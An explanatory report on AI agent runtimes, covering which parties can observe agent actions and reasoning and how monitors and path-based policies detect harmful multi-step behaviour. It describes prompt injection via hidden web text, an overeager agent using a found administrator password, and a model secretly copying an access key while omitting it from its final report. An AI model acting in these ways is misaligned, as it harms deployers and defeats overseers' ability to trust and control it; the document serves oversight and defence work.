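# Agent Orchestration Platforms as Points for Detecting Dangerous Agent Behaviour

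## What is an agent runtime, and who runs it?

An AI agent is a system in which a model, usually a large language model, chooses a series of actions to complete a task. The model only reads and produces text, so it cannot open a database or send an email on its own. Separate software, called the agent runtime, gives the model its instructions, reads its output, carries out the actions it requests and returns the results to it. Engineers also call this software, or the core of it, a harness or a scaffold.

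Several large companies now sell runtimes as a service. An agent's actions go through its runtime, so whoever operates the runtime might be well placed to notice dangerous behaviour. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, 2024) made an early version of this argument. Companies that run agents for users tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs, so they could watch its actions in real time, keep logs for later review, and attach an identifier that lets a bank or website recognise it as an agent. When the paper was written, agents could do little more than search the web and add calendar events. Agents have since become far more capable, and it has become harder to say which company "runs" one.

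### The agent loop

Suppose an analyst in a company's finance department asks an agent to prepare the quarterly customer report and send it to the company's accountants, an outside firm. The work goes roughly like this:

1. The runtime assembles the context, meaning the text that the model will read: standing instructions from the company, a description of each tool the agent may use, and the analyst's request. It sends all of this to the model, which usually sits on servers belonging to the model developer or a cloud provider.
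2. The model replies with a tool call, a short structured piece of text that names a tool and the inputs for it. Here it names the customer database and a query. Nothing has happened to the database yet. The runtime reads the call, checks that the agent may use this tool, adds the access key and runs the query. It then appends the returned rows to the context and sends the longer text back to the model.
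3. The model's next reply requests a web page with industry figures for comparison. The runtime fetches the page and appends its text. From here on the context contains words written by a stranger.
4. The model writes a script that merges the two sets of figures and draws charts. The runtime executes it, preferably in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network addresses the script can reach.
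5. The model calls the email tool with an address, a covering note and the finished report. The runtime passes these to the email provider, and the data leave the company.
6. The model replies with a plain message that the report has gone out. The reply contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

That example involves four tool calls and five calls to the model. Real runs can be much longer. AWS's *Host agent or tools with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* gives a limit of eight hours for a single workload on Amazon's service. An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the job, each with its own loop. A run's trace is the ordered record of its instructions, model outputs, tool calls and results.

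Software can block an action after the model requests it and before the runtime performs it. But it would have little reason to block any of the four calls considered alone, because finance departments routinely query databases, look up figures, run scripts and email accountants. If something is wrong with this run, it will probably show only in how the steps fit together.

The runtime can be split into programs that run in different places. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes separating the harness ("the brain"), which calls the model and keeps the loop going, from the sandbox ("the hands"), where the agent's code executes. In this design, the session record and stored passwords stay outside the sandbox to keep them apart from code the agent has written. The split also lets one company run the harness while another runs the sandbox.

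### The parties

The model developer trains the model and usually serves it through an interface. The runtime operator runs the software that carries out the loop. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent and gives it access to its own systems, in this case the company that owns the customer database. The user is the analyst. The job also depends on the providers of tools such as the email service, the cloud company that rents out the servers, and the owner of the website that supplied the industry figures. Each of these handles only one part of the job. The website's owner, for example, receives a request for a page and cannot tell that a customer database is involved.

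The word "deployer" has two meanings in this literature. Chan uses it for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that run agents for users. The European Union's AI Act uses it for anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for purely personal activity. In the quarterly-report case, the deployer would be the platform in Chan's sense and the company with the finance department in the Act's. "Runtime operator" is a plainer name for Chan's deployer, and it leaves "deployer" for the Act's sense.

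### Three arrangements, and how they mix

In the simplest arrangement, the model developer also supplies the runtime. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known examples. Both began as tools for programmers, but an agent that can write and run code can also do much other office work, including the quarterly report.

In a second arrangement, a hosting company runs the agent using a model that another company developed. Google's hosting product, Agent Runtime, is part of its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which Google Cloud's *Agent Platform overview* describes as an evolution of the older Vertex AI service, with more than 200 models available. According to Google Cloud, customers can bring agents built with Google's own development kit or with outside frameworks (libraries of ready-made code for building the loop) such as LangGraph, LlamaIndex and CrewAI. Amazon's equivalent,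 Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime, accepts any framework and any language model, including those of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It gives each session its own small virtual machine, which it destroys afterwards. Microsoft's version is called Foundry Agent Service. The term "third party" fits these hosts only loosely, since Google also develops models. An agent that runs on Google's service and calls Google's Gemini model belongs to the first arrangement.

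In the third, the deployer runs an open-source framework on its own machines. An outside AI company may then handle only the model calls, and if the deployer also runs its own copy of an open model, no outside AI company handles those either.

Real products do not fit this scheme neatly. Claude Code works through the terminal, the text window where a user types commands. When the analyst runs it on a laptop, Anthropic has written the runtime and serves the model, but the loop and the commands run on the analyst's machine. Codex can work the same way, and OpenAI publishes the source code of its harness, so users can change it.

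Hosting is ambiguous too. Microsoft offers "hosted agents", for which the customer writes the code that decides how to handle each tool call and Microsoft runs that code in a container, a sealed software package. It also offers "prompt agents", which the customer only configures. For prompt agents built on the new Microsoft Copilot harness, in public preview since November, Hollan (2026) writes in *What's new in Foundry Agent Service at Ignite 2026* that "Microsoft runs the agent loop and sandbox". Microsoft is the runtime operator in both cases, but with hosted agents the customer controls the logic of the loop.

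Anthropic, Amazon or the customer can operate the runtime of essentially the same product, Claude Managed Agents, so you can't tell from the name who runs it. Anthropic first hosted the whole service, then let customers keep the sandbox on their own servers. Anthropic's *Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter* (2026) announced a private beta in which customers can run the whole service themselves, including the harness, the stored credentials and the session history. They can send model requests to Anthropic, to a cloud provider or through their own gateway. A preview of Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock followed three weeks later. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) describes it as Anthropic's harness on a service operated by AWS, Amazon's cloud business.

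| Set-up | Who runs the loop | Where the agent's script executes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex on a laptop | The user, with the model developer's software | The user's machine |
| Claude Managed Agents, fully hosted | Anthropic | Infrastructure that Anthropic runs |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted sandbox | Anthropic | The customer's environment |
| Claude Managed Agents, self-hosted | The customer | The customer's environment |
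| Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock | AWS | The customer's AWS environment |
| Foundry prompt agent on the Copilot harness | Microsoft | Microsoft's sandbox |
| Foundry hosted agent | Microsoft hosts loop code that the customer wrote | Depends on the customer's code and tools |
| Open-source framework on the deployer's servers | The deployer | Usually the deployer's servers |

Even when a runtime is in the customer's environment, the provider may manage part of it. AWS's *Runtime Instances and capacity providers* describes an option in which agents run on servers that AWS manages inside the customer's account, and AWS and the customer share responsibility for security.

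### Four sources of harm

Suppose the email to the outside address contains the full customer table, including names and account numbers. Four different causes could each produce much the same trace, showing a query, a web page, a script and an email.

The customer may have wanted it. Someone with stolen database credentials signs up to a platform, connects the database and describes the theft as a quarterly report. The agent does as instructed, and the deployer will not raise the alarm because the deployer is the thief. (If the culprit is a single dishonest analyst, the company is still a victim and has every reason to help.)

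The web page could also have caused this. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in content that an agent reads, to redirect it from the user's task. The page of industry figures might contain invisible text telling any AI system that reads it to attach the customer table and copy in another address. The model receives its instructions and the content it reads in one stream of text, and it may fail to distinguish them. The attacker is then an outsider, and both the user and the deployer would want someone to stop the email.

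It could equally be an accident. One kind of accident is an overeager action, in which an agent tries to finish the user's task by taking a harmful step that the user didn't authorise. The model might attach the raw table so that the accountants can check the totals. If the database denies it access, it might find an administrator's password in a file and use that. Accidents also include plain mistakes, such as choosing the wrong recipient.

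The last possibility is that the model is pursuing a goal that neither the user nor an attacker gave it. In the quarterly-report task, the script might also copy an access key to a place where a later run could pick it up, without the model mentioning this in its final message. A trace will rarely prove that the model had such a goal, since copying the key could also be a mistake.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) separates malicious use from malfunctions, and divides malfunctions into reliability problems and loss of control. Three of the four sources of dangerous behaviour fit that scheme easily. Prompt injection falls between malicious use and malfunction, because a malicious person exploits an agent that is working for someone else. Who can be relied on for oversight depends on the source. A deployer's own alarms are useful against injection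 and accidents, but useless when the deployer is the criminal. If the model has its own goal, its account of what it did is the least trustworthy evidence.

### What companies disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 prominent general-purpose commercial agents available at the end of 2025 (12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms). It records 45 fields of information about each, drawn from public material. Nearly all of the agents depend on three families of models: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The main exceptions come from Chinese developers, who run their own models.

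Eight of the fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. Across the 30 agents, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields. The share of empty entries was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only system with public information in all eight fields, while Moonshot AI and Manus each had it in one. For many of the business agents, the researchers could not tell from public documents whether anyone monitors individual runs.

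An empty entry means only that a company published nothing about a practice, which it may still follow. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests themselves. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies supplied substantive comments. The selection rules also exclude development frameworks and agents that companies build for internal use, so the Index covers little of what deployers run themselves. Still, a buyer choosing a platform for the quarterly report would have had to rely on the same public documents and what the salesperson said.

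The Index also shows how responsibility for an agent is divided among several companies. HubSpot's Breeze, one of the business platforms, lets customers build agents by filling in templates and runs them on OpenAI's models. The customer decides what the agent is for, HubSpot handles the orchestration, and OpenAI trained the model. Staufer and colleagues observe that the platform cannot anticipate every use, and that the business using it cannot inspect the model.

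Model developers cannot necessarily oversee this activity, even though so much of it relies on three model families, because they do not always receive the traffic. Amazon states that model providers have no access to customer content when customers run Claude through Bedrock in their own data centres.

The runtime operator, the model developer or the deployer may be best placed to notice and stop harm that unfolds over many steps. The operator's software handles the tool calls in order and can refuse one before it runs. The developer supplies models to many platforms and can change how those models behave. The deployer knows what the report was for, who should have received it and which data the agent had a legitimate reason to access.

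## What can each party see while an agent works?

Suppose the analyst's agent runs on an outside company's platform. The platform operates the loop and the sandbox, and it calls a model through the model developer's own interface. The customer database belongs to the deployer, although another firm may host it, and an outside provider handles the email. Each company can see the part of the job that passes through its systems in readable form. Its contracts and privacy law limit what it may store or look at afterwards.

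### The quarterly report, step by step

When the analyst signs in and asks for the report, the platform receives the request and the analyst's account details. It sends the model developer the request, the company's standing instructions and the tool descriptions. The developer knows which platform is calling but may know nothing about the analyst. OpenAI lets its customers attach a "safety identifier" that distinguishes one end user from another, but does not require it.

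The model then writes a database query. The developer can see the query and any reasoning the model wrote beforehand before anyone else, because its servers generate the text. The runtime receives the query, adds the access key and runs it. The database host can see the query, the login used and the rows returned, but not the reason for the query. The runtime then adds the rows to the context and sends them to the developer, so the developer also receives customer data.

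The agent next requests a page of industry figures. The website's owner sees the request. The runtime receives the original page, and the developer receives the version the runtime passes on, which may have been converted to plain text or cut short. Any hidden instruction that reaches the model also reaches the developer.

What the script does is harder to follow. The developer sees its text and the output the runtime returns, which might be a single line confirming that the charts are ready. But a script can open files and contact other servers without printing anything, and only the company running the sandbox, here the platform, is well placed to record this. If the customer keeps the sandbox on its own servers, the company running the loop knows little more than the developer about what the script did.

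For the email, the model supplies an address, a covering note and perhaps just the name of a file in the sandbox. In that case the developer may never receive the attachment itself. The platform has it, and so does the email provider, which also learns whether the message arrived. But if the agent sent it from the analyst's account, the provider's records look exactly as they would if the analyst had sent it. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026), in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, make this point about any agent that uses a person's credentials. (They work at Aurite AI, which builds software for controlling agents.)

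The loop stops when the model reports that the job is done. If the full customer table went to a stranger, most of the harm will happen afterwards and won't appear in the trace.

### Does only the runtime operator see tool calls?

Model developers' own documentation shows that they can see at least the calls a model requests and the results it gets back, even though the runtime carries out the calls.

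A model needs to read the earlier steps each time it writes the next one. With Anthropic's interface, the runtime keeps the history and sends it again at every turn. OpenAI can also store the history itself, in which case the runtime sends only the new result and a reference to the previous response. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, documentation for software that connects programs to many model providers, calls the first design stateless and the second stateful. In both designs, the developer's servers have the conversation when the model writes its next step. By the fifth model call in the quarterly-report task, they have normally received all four tool calls and their results.

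This assumes that the developer serves the model. When AWS serves Claude through Bedrock, Amazon gets the transcript and, by Amazon's account, Anthropic does not. Chan also noted in 2024 that companies with access to such information may choose not to use it, for example because of privacy concerns.

The runtime operator does have a better view of what actually happened, because the developer gets only the runtime's account. The runtime might have refused the query, run it twice after a timeout or removed some columns from the result. A person might have changed the email before approving it. The developer learns of any of this only if the runtime puts it in the context.

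Anthropic and OpenAI both now check whether a runtime has altered the earlier transcript. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for its models' reasoning feature, changing an earlier message on recent models invalidates any reasoning that came after it, and the request may then fail. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI discards reasoning if the runtime has rewritten an earlier tool result. It describes discarding reasoning as one of its safeguards against distillation, the use of one model's output to train another. These checks could expose a runtime that alters the transcript partway through a run, but they can't show that the transcript was accurate to begin with. If the runtime reports that an email went to the accountants when it went to someone else, and never changes that report, the transcript will pass. OpenAI's check also lets a runtime delete whole items from the history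 if it leaves the rest unchanged.

A runtime takes some actions without using a model. For example, a platform could have a fixed rule that copies every finished report to a shared folder, and the developer would see no sign of it.

A model's developer also can't see the steps that go to another company's model. A platform might use Claude to plan the report and a GPT model to write the script, and each developer would see only its own part and any history the platform included. A thief could ask one model for a query that exports the customer table "for a backup" and ask a second to email a backup file, and neither request would be alarming on its own. Chan et al. (2024) warned that a user might build an agent out of several companies' systems, none of them significant enough on its own to justify monitoring. A platform that handled both requests could connect them, so a careful thief would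 avoid platforms and run the agent loop on a private machine.

Subagents cause a similar problem because each has its own context, so the developer receives several conversations and has to work out that they belong to one job. The 2024 paper identified a lack of methods for determining when an agent had created a subagent. When the runtime starts the subagents, an operator can record which agent requested each one. Subagents are still hard to detect if an agent writes a script that calls another model directly, because from outside the sandbox the call may look like any other network connection.

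The table sets out the position for the outside platform described above.

| | Model developer | Runtime operator | Deployer | Database or email provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User identity | The platform's account; the analyst only if the platform passes on an identifier | The analyst's account | The analyst and their role in the company | The login that the agent uses |
| Instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the background to them | No |
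| Model reasoning | Full text | Encrypted text, with a summary on request | Any summary that the operator shares | No |
| Tool calls requested | Yes | Yes | If the platform shares the trace | No, unless the runtime carries them out |
| Calls actually executed | Only as the runtime reports them | Yes, but it must log a script's inner steps separately | Those that touch its own systems | Those that use its service |
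| Results | Whatever the runtime puts in the context | Yes | If the platform shares the trace | Its own replies |
| Credentials used | Not normally, unless one turns up in text the agent reads | Yes, if it stores or adds them | Yes, for those it issued | Which login, but not who or what is behind it |
| Subagents | Separate conversations to piece together | Yes, for those its software starts | If the platform shares the trace | No |
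| Effects in the world | No | Little beyond the tools' replies | Effects on its own data, staff and customers, often later | Delivered messages and changed records |

When one company develops the model and hosts the runtime, as Anthropic does with the fully hosted version of Claude Managed Agents, it can see everything in the first two columns. Anthropic also wrote Claude Code, but when someone uses it on a laptop, the loop runs on the user's machine, so Anthropic sees something closer to the first column alone.

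### Who can read the model's reasoning?

Suppose again that the email contains the full customer table. Before making the call, the model may have written that the accountants would want every row so they could check the totals. Or it may have written that the web page contained an instruction to attach the table. The tool call could be identical in both cases, but the first is an overeager action and the second results from a prompt injection. Anyone who could read the reasoning would have a good chance of telling them apart.

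Companies now commonly use a second language model to monitor an agent. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) explains that this monitor may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. A platform that buys its model from Anthropic or OpenAI can't normally give its monitor the raw reasoning, because neither company's interface returns it.

Anthropic encrypts the full text of the model's reasoning and sends it to the runtime in a field called the signature. The runtime can't read this field, but has to send it back unchanged with the tool results so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Through the interface's settings, a customer can get at most a summary written by a different model, and on recent models this is off by default. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in an ordinary reply is unreliable, since several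 of the models may refuse. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes the same encrypted field for Claude on Amazon Bedrock.

OpenAI also withholds raw reasoning from customers but offers summaries on request. It may require customers to verify their organisation before they can get summaries for its latest models. It also reports how many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) the model used for reasoning. From this count, an operator can tell that the model reasoned at length before sending the email, but not what it reasoned about.

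Users who run the software themselves face the same limit. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes opening the session logs that Claude Code had saved on disk and finding a 600-character signature but no reasoning text. McCanna understood from Anthropic's documentation that the full text was available only under an enterprise agreement, so some large customers may have had more access than the standard interface gives.

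This gap comes from company policy. An operator that runs its own copy of an open model can see all of the reasoning, because its own servers generate it. Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse, and any developer would worry about competitors training on the full text. As a side effect, a platform using one of the strongest models may have less information for detecting dangerous behaviour than one using a weaker open model.

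As a partial substitute, some Anthropic models can write a short progress update before a tool call, covering what they have just found and what they will do next. In the quarterly-report task, an update might read "Figures merged. Sending the report to the accountants." An operator can display these updates or give them to a monitor. But the updates are again summaries, the model can skip them, and models write fewer of them in long chains of tool calls, where a monitor would need them most. Models also write them for the person watching, so a model with a goal of its own could leave that goal out.

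Operators therefore have to judge agents mainly by their actions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), that monitoring actions alone has become less reliable with recent models.

### What only the deployer knows

A platform might see that an agent has emailed 40,000 customer records to an outside address, but it can't tell from this whether anything is wrong. The address may belong to the deployer's accountants, who may need the full table every December for the annual audit and may have signed a confidentiality agreement. The deployer may also have changed accountants last month, which would explain why the agent hasn't emailed this address before. Someone at the deployer would know these things, but may well not have written them into the agent's instructions.

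AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), an introduction to monitoring AI systems, lists attempts at unauthorised actions among the things monitoring should detect. To detect them, a monitor needs to know which actions are authorised. The analyst's request gives a little of this information by naming the accountants as the recipients. It doesn't mention which columns are confidential, because a human colleague would already know.

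Oswal and Cadeddu argue that a better model wouldn't solve this. They treat alignment as a property of the model and authority as a property of the deployment, so even a perfectly aligned agent needs someone to set limits on which payments it may make. Standard security controls are too coarse to help much. A network rule can allow an agent to reach the email service, but the recipient and the attachments are what matter. Oswal and Cadeddu also think a vendor could never list every possible action, because each customer chooses its own tools and the model decides how to use them, so the customer has to write the list.

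The system tries to collect this knowledge as the agent works. It refuses any action that the customer hasn't defined, records the attempt and shows it to an administrator, who can decide whether to define the action. The record contains the names of the action's parameters, such as "recipient" and "attachment", but not their values, since nobody has yet decided which values are safe to keep. The log has one row for each type of action because an agent, unlike a person, could otherwise fill it by repeatedly retrying a refused action.

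This seems a sensible way to get the deployer's knowledge into the runtime, but the paper describes a design in private pilots and measures no outcomes. How well it works would depend largely on the administrator, who may be tempted to approve whatever stops the alerts.

The deployer can't see everything either. Anyone who can call a model's interface can create an agent, so a company can't rely on a list of registered agents, as Oswal and Cadeddu point out. A platform's operator at least knows which agents run on it.

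How useful the deployer's knowledge is depends on the source of the danger. For hijacked and overeager agents, it is probably the best evidence available, because an email to an unapproved address is suspicious whatever caused it. It also helps against a dishonest analyst, whose employer never approved the theft. But a criminal deployer will approve the stolen data's destination. The operator and developer then have to rely on the instructions and the trace, and the deployer will have disguised the theft as an ordinary job, such as a quarterly report.

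### The proposal of 2024 and what came of it

Much of this debate goes back to a 2024 paper by Chan et al. They used "deployer" both for a company that runs a finished agent and for one that only serves a model for others to build on, and noted in a footnote that these companies were also the model developers at the time. It was therefore reasonable to assume that one company could see the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their execution, but on a third-party platform these are now split between two companies.

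The paper assessed three measures and recommended more research before any were made compulsory. One was an agent identifier, which tells other parties that they are dealing with an agent. In the quarterly-report task, it could be a line of text attached to the request that reaches the email provider. A simple version would state only that an agent sent the message. A fuller one would identify the particular agent and refer to an "agent card" listing its user, permissions and any safety tests. The provider could then tell the agent's emails from the analyst's, and an investigator could trace a bad one back to the operator. But according to the paper, an agent could get around this by using a website the way a person would, and users running their own agents could attach any identifier they liked unless an independent body certified them.

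A second measure was real-time monitoring. Chan and co-authors thought it would work best for clear rules, such as spending limits or a ban on sending out sensitive data, because the software has to decide at once. The operator could pause a suspicious run until the user confirmed it, much as a bank holds an unusual payment. Monitoring of this kind needn't involve storing anything. They also wanted it to cover groups of agents, since price-fixing, for example, might be visible only in how the agents' prices move together.

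Activity logs have been proposed for investigating harm that nobody recognises at the time. The operator's logs would help explain how a tool affected the agent, and the tool provider's logs would reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. A user can start a new agent with an old one's memory, so investigators might have to combine the logs of several agents and keep them long after a run ends.

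Logging was already the easiest of these to find in practice. Frameworks for building agents recorded some actions when the paper appeared, and hosted runtimes such as Anthropic's now keep a session record. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can design agents to document their own activity in detail, which human agents don't do, but it still considers visibility limited, partly because agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring. The record is also harder to trust because the operator usually keeps the record of its own conduct. Oswal and Cadeddu sign each entry and link it mathematically to the earlier ones, so that a customer can check an exported copy with independent software. An operator with access to both the database and the signing keys could still rewrite the record, but anyone with an earlier copy could prove it.

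Real-time monitoring is harder to assess from outside, given how little Staufer and colleagues could find out about it from public documents.

Progress on identifiers has been uneven. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support them. In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, Chan later argued that private companies would build most such systems anyway, because websites want to tell legitimate agents from malicious ones. Chan cited Google's protocol for communication between agents as an early example but gave no figures for adoption. OpenAI's safety identifier helps the developer distinguish end users, but it doesn't show an email provider that an agent is at work.

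Chan expected companies to have much weaker reasons to share what they see, because customers rarely choose an agent for its effect on everyone else. In one of Chan's examples, an attacker plants a prompt injection on a supplier's website and hijacks the agents of several businesses that use the same product. If the page of industry figures contained such an attack, each deployer would notice one strange email at most. A platform hosting several of those agents could see that, in run after run, they produced the same kind of email after reading that page.

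## How can a series of ordinary steps be recognised as harmful?

To produce the quarterly report, the analyst's agent needs permission to read the customer database and to email people outside the company. Together, these permissions also let it send the whole customer table to a stranger.

A query and a later email can each look harmless on their own but together leak data, because the email's attachment may contain what the agent read three tool calls earlier.

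A combination of steps is rarer than each step alone, which makes it a more useful warning. Suppose a platform runs 10,000 sessions a day. An agent exports a whole customer table in 100 of them, and emails a file to an address it hasn't used before in 1,000. If the two steps are unrelated, about ten sessions will contain both. A small team could investigate ten sessions a day, but not 1,000. Most of the ten would still be innocent, for example because a company has changed accountants and is sending its customer records to the new one.

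### Scoring the path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, turned this idea into a formal framework. One of their examples is an agent that prepares a quarterly report from customer records, financial databases and web pages, then emails the result. They argue that rules for agents should apply to the path, meaning the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far. Each step has a type (a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a handover to another agent), an input and an output. A policy is then a function:

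$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0, 1]$$

- $A$ is the agent's identity, along with whatever the organisation has registered about it, such as its purpose and owner.
- $P_i$ is the path up to step $i$.
- $s^*$ is the next action the agent proposes, such as an email with its address and attachment. Its result is still unknown.
- $\Sigma$ is the organisation's shared record of what all its agents have done, for example which of them have read which kinds of data.
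- The output is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate policy $j$.

Their policy against leaks uses sensitivity labels. The organisation assigns a level to each kind of data, and the software records the highest level the agent has accessed. If the next action would send data outside the organisation, the score is that level divided by the highest level on the scale. Otherwise, the score is 0.

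To try this on the quarterly report, suppose the company's scale runs from 0 for public information to 5 for its most closely guarded secrets. The customer table is at 4, while the industry figures and the company's published price list are at 0. Suppose also that another policy limits the length of runs, with a score that rises evenly from 0 to 1 at 70 steps. When the model proposes the email, the agent has completed seven steps (four model calls and three tool calls). The framework combines the policies into one score for the step:

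$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

The table compares two runs that end in an email with the same address, covering note and attachment name. The runs differ only in which data the agent queried at the start.

| | Agent read the customer table | Agent read the public price list |
|---|---|---|
| Email permission (0 = allowed) | 0 | 0 |
| Leak policy | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0/5 = 0 |
| Length policy | 7/70 = 0.1 | 7/70 = 0.1 |
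| Combined score | 1 − (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82 | 1 − (1 × 0.9) = 0.10 |

The organisation decides what to do at each score. It might allow the email to be sent if the score is below 0.3, ask a person if it is higher, and end the task if it is above 0.95. Stopping every task would prevent all violations but also all useful work, so Kaptein and colleagues define the goal as getting the most value from all the agents together while keeping the expected number of violating tasks below a limit the organisation sets.

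The calculation takes little compute because, for most policies, the software can track a few running values instead of rereading the whole path before each action. It might track values such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval. A runtime operator could easily keep these values, but the deployer has to supply the labels, because a table's name doesn't indicate how much harm its release would do.

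Detecting some violations also requires the shared record. In another of the paper's examples, a bank maintains a barrier between the agents that advise companies and the agents that trade shares. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then hands a task to a trading agent. Each stays within its own permissions, but together they breach the barrier, and someone looking at either agent's path alone wouldn't notice.

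### How much do the scores mean?

The 0.8 in the table is a ratio of two labels that somebody chose, so it doesn't mean that eight in ten such emails are leaks. To turn scores into probabilities, a company would need many traces in which people had marked the true violations. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that there aren't yet enough of these traces.

The leak policy as defined also ignores the recipient, so sending a report to the accountants scores 0.8, the same as sending it to a stranger. Even a report that contains only totals scores 0.8, because the highest sensitivity level never falls during a run. A company that blocked at this score would therefore block its own quarterly report. The deployer would have to add exceptions for particular recipients, which again requires knowledge that the platform doesn't have.

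The combining formula gives the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are statistically independent. If two policies each return 0.5 because of the same customer table, the combined score is 0.75, although there is only one reason for concern. Low scores also add up, so ten policies at 0.05 each produce a combined score of 0.40. The paper notes this danger and recommends running new policies for a while without enforcing them.

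The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with Kyvvu, a Dutch company whose policy engine the paper describes as an example implementation, so they have a commercial interest in concluding that organisations need one. The point about the read and the email holds regardless, since anyone can check it. Testing would be needed to show whether such an engine works well in a real company. Kyvvu treats its scores as indications of severity, not as probabilities.

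### What the usual safeguards miss

Kaptein and colleagues review the safeguards a company may already have and argue that all are worth keeping, but that none can enforce a rule that depends on earlier steps.

Instructions to the model are the easiest safeguard to add. A company can tell its agent never to send customer data outside the company without approval, and the agent will then do so less often. But instructions alone won't stop the agent from emailing the data if the model misreads them or follows hidden text on a web page instead.

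Access permissions usually allow or block a whole type of action, such as sending email, regardless of what the agent has read beforehand. This weakness is greatest in coarse permissions. A rule that let the agent email only the accountants would stop an email to a stranger without tracking the agent's earlier steps. Oswal and Cadeddu's system, which refuses any action the customer hasn't defined, works along these lines. But such a rule wouldn't stop the agent from sending the accountants something they had no right to see.

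A content filter examines what is in the email, so one that recognises account numbers will probably catch an agent attaching the raw customer table. The paper's example is harder to catch because the agent reads confidential deal data before writing the message. A filter can find a social security number, but it can't detect that earlier step, and an email saying in ordinary words that one company will soon buy another contains no suspicious pattern.

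Many agents also include checks in their own code, such as a step where the model reviews its own answer. An agent that can write and run code could in principle bypass these checks, and nobody else can enforce them independently.

A human reviewer who saw the whole path might well judge the email better than any formula. But a reviewer asked to approve the email may see only that email, or have two minutes to read a very long record. A large group of agents can also generate more requests than people can consider, and an earlier step may already have done the damage by the time a request arrives. Kaptein and colleagues therefore think a path policy should request approval at selected moments and show the reviewer the relevant earlier steps.

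Path policies have gaps too. They normally count a script as one step, so a script that copies the table and sends it elsewhere can hide the whole leak unless the sandbox records what the script does. They also rely on agents not planning around the thresholds. Kaptein and colleagues considered this a reasonable assumption for the agents of early 2026, but a fragile one. It looks more fragile since AISI reported in December that action-only monitoring has become less reliable with recent models. One possible improvement is to simulate where the path is heading before allowing the next step. That would probably require a model's judgement, but Kaptein and colleagues want policies to give the same result every time so that an auditor can check them.

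### Google's search for unusual sessions

A path policy can catch only the sequences of steps that someone thought to specify. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection instead looks for sessions that differ from an agent's normal activity. *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) described how it works in September, when it was in private preview. A statistical pass that takes little compute scans all the traffic for unusual sessions, which a language model then examines in detail. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a further stage that examines individual tool calls and their inputs.

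Pogorelec gives the example of an agent with a tool for listing a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. Each call is a normal use of the tool, and the agent may produce no errors and break no explicit rule. But the number and pattern of the calls are unusual. The user may be checking stock or copying the catalogue for a competitor. Google can't distinguish between these using statistics, so it passes unusual sessions to a language model.

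The two-stage design saves money, because running a language model over every session would be expensive, but the model never examines a session that looks statistically normal. A session in which a quarterly report is stolen might look normal, because it has one query, one web page, one script and one email, just like last quarter's, and may differ only in the email address. The leak policy in the table would give this session a high score, but it would give last quarter's session the same score.

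Findings are meant for human review, and each includes a severity level, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions. Google Cloud also provides a field for the likelihood, from 0 to 1, that the session contains a true anomaly. The analysis runs on logs in near real time, outside the agent's loop, to avoid slowing the agent down. The agent could therefore send an email before the alert appears.

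Google's older detectors look for single events. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists one that detects commands searching for Google Cloud passwords or keys, and another that detects programs hiding data inside ordinary-looking files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* describes the anomaly service as working alongside this kind of detection, which also covers connections to internet addresses with a bad reputation. Using both makes sense because some commands are suspicious whatever came before them.

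The service covers far fewer agents than Google could monitor as the runtime's operator. It works only for agents on Google's Agent Runtime that use Google's development kit for Python. An agent built with LangGraph can run on the same servers, but the service won't discover it. Customers must also log full prompts and responses and switch the analysis on. Someone who opened an account to steal data has no reason to do that, so in its present form the service mainly helps honest customers watch their own agents.

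Customers can't yet tell the service what counts as abnormal in their own business, but Google is working on this. A Google engineer quoted by Pogorelec says they will be able to write detectors in ordinary language, combine them with fixed rules and test them on past traffic. That would give Google some of the knowledge that only the deployer now has.

### Cisco's rules for multi-step attacks

Cisco open-sourced Project Quarry at the end of October. Townsend's (2026) *Cisco Open Sources Quarry to Catch AI Agent Attacks Hidden in Harmless Steps* describes it as a rule language for attacks that emerge only across several actions that are each harmless. Goodtech's *Cisco publie Quarry en open source pour surveiller les agents d'IA* compares it to Snort and YARA, older tools whose shared formats let security staff exchange rules for recognising network intrusions and malicious files.

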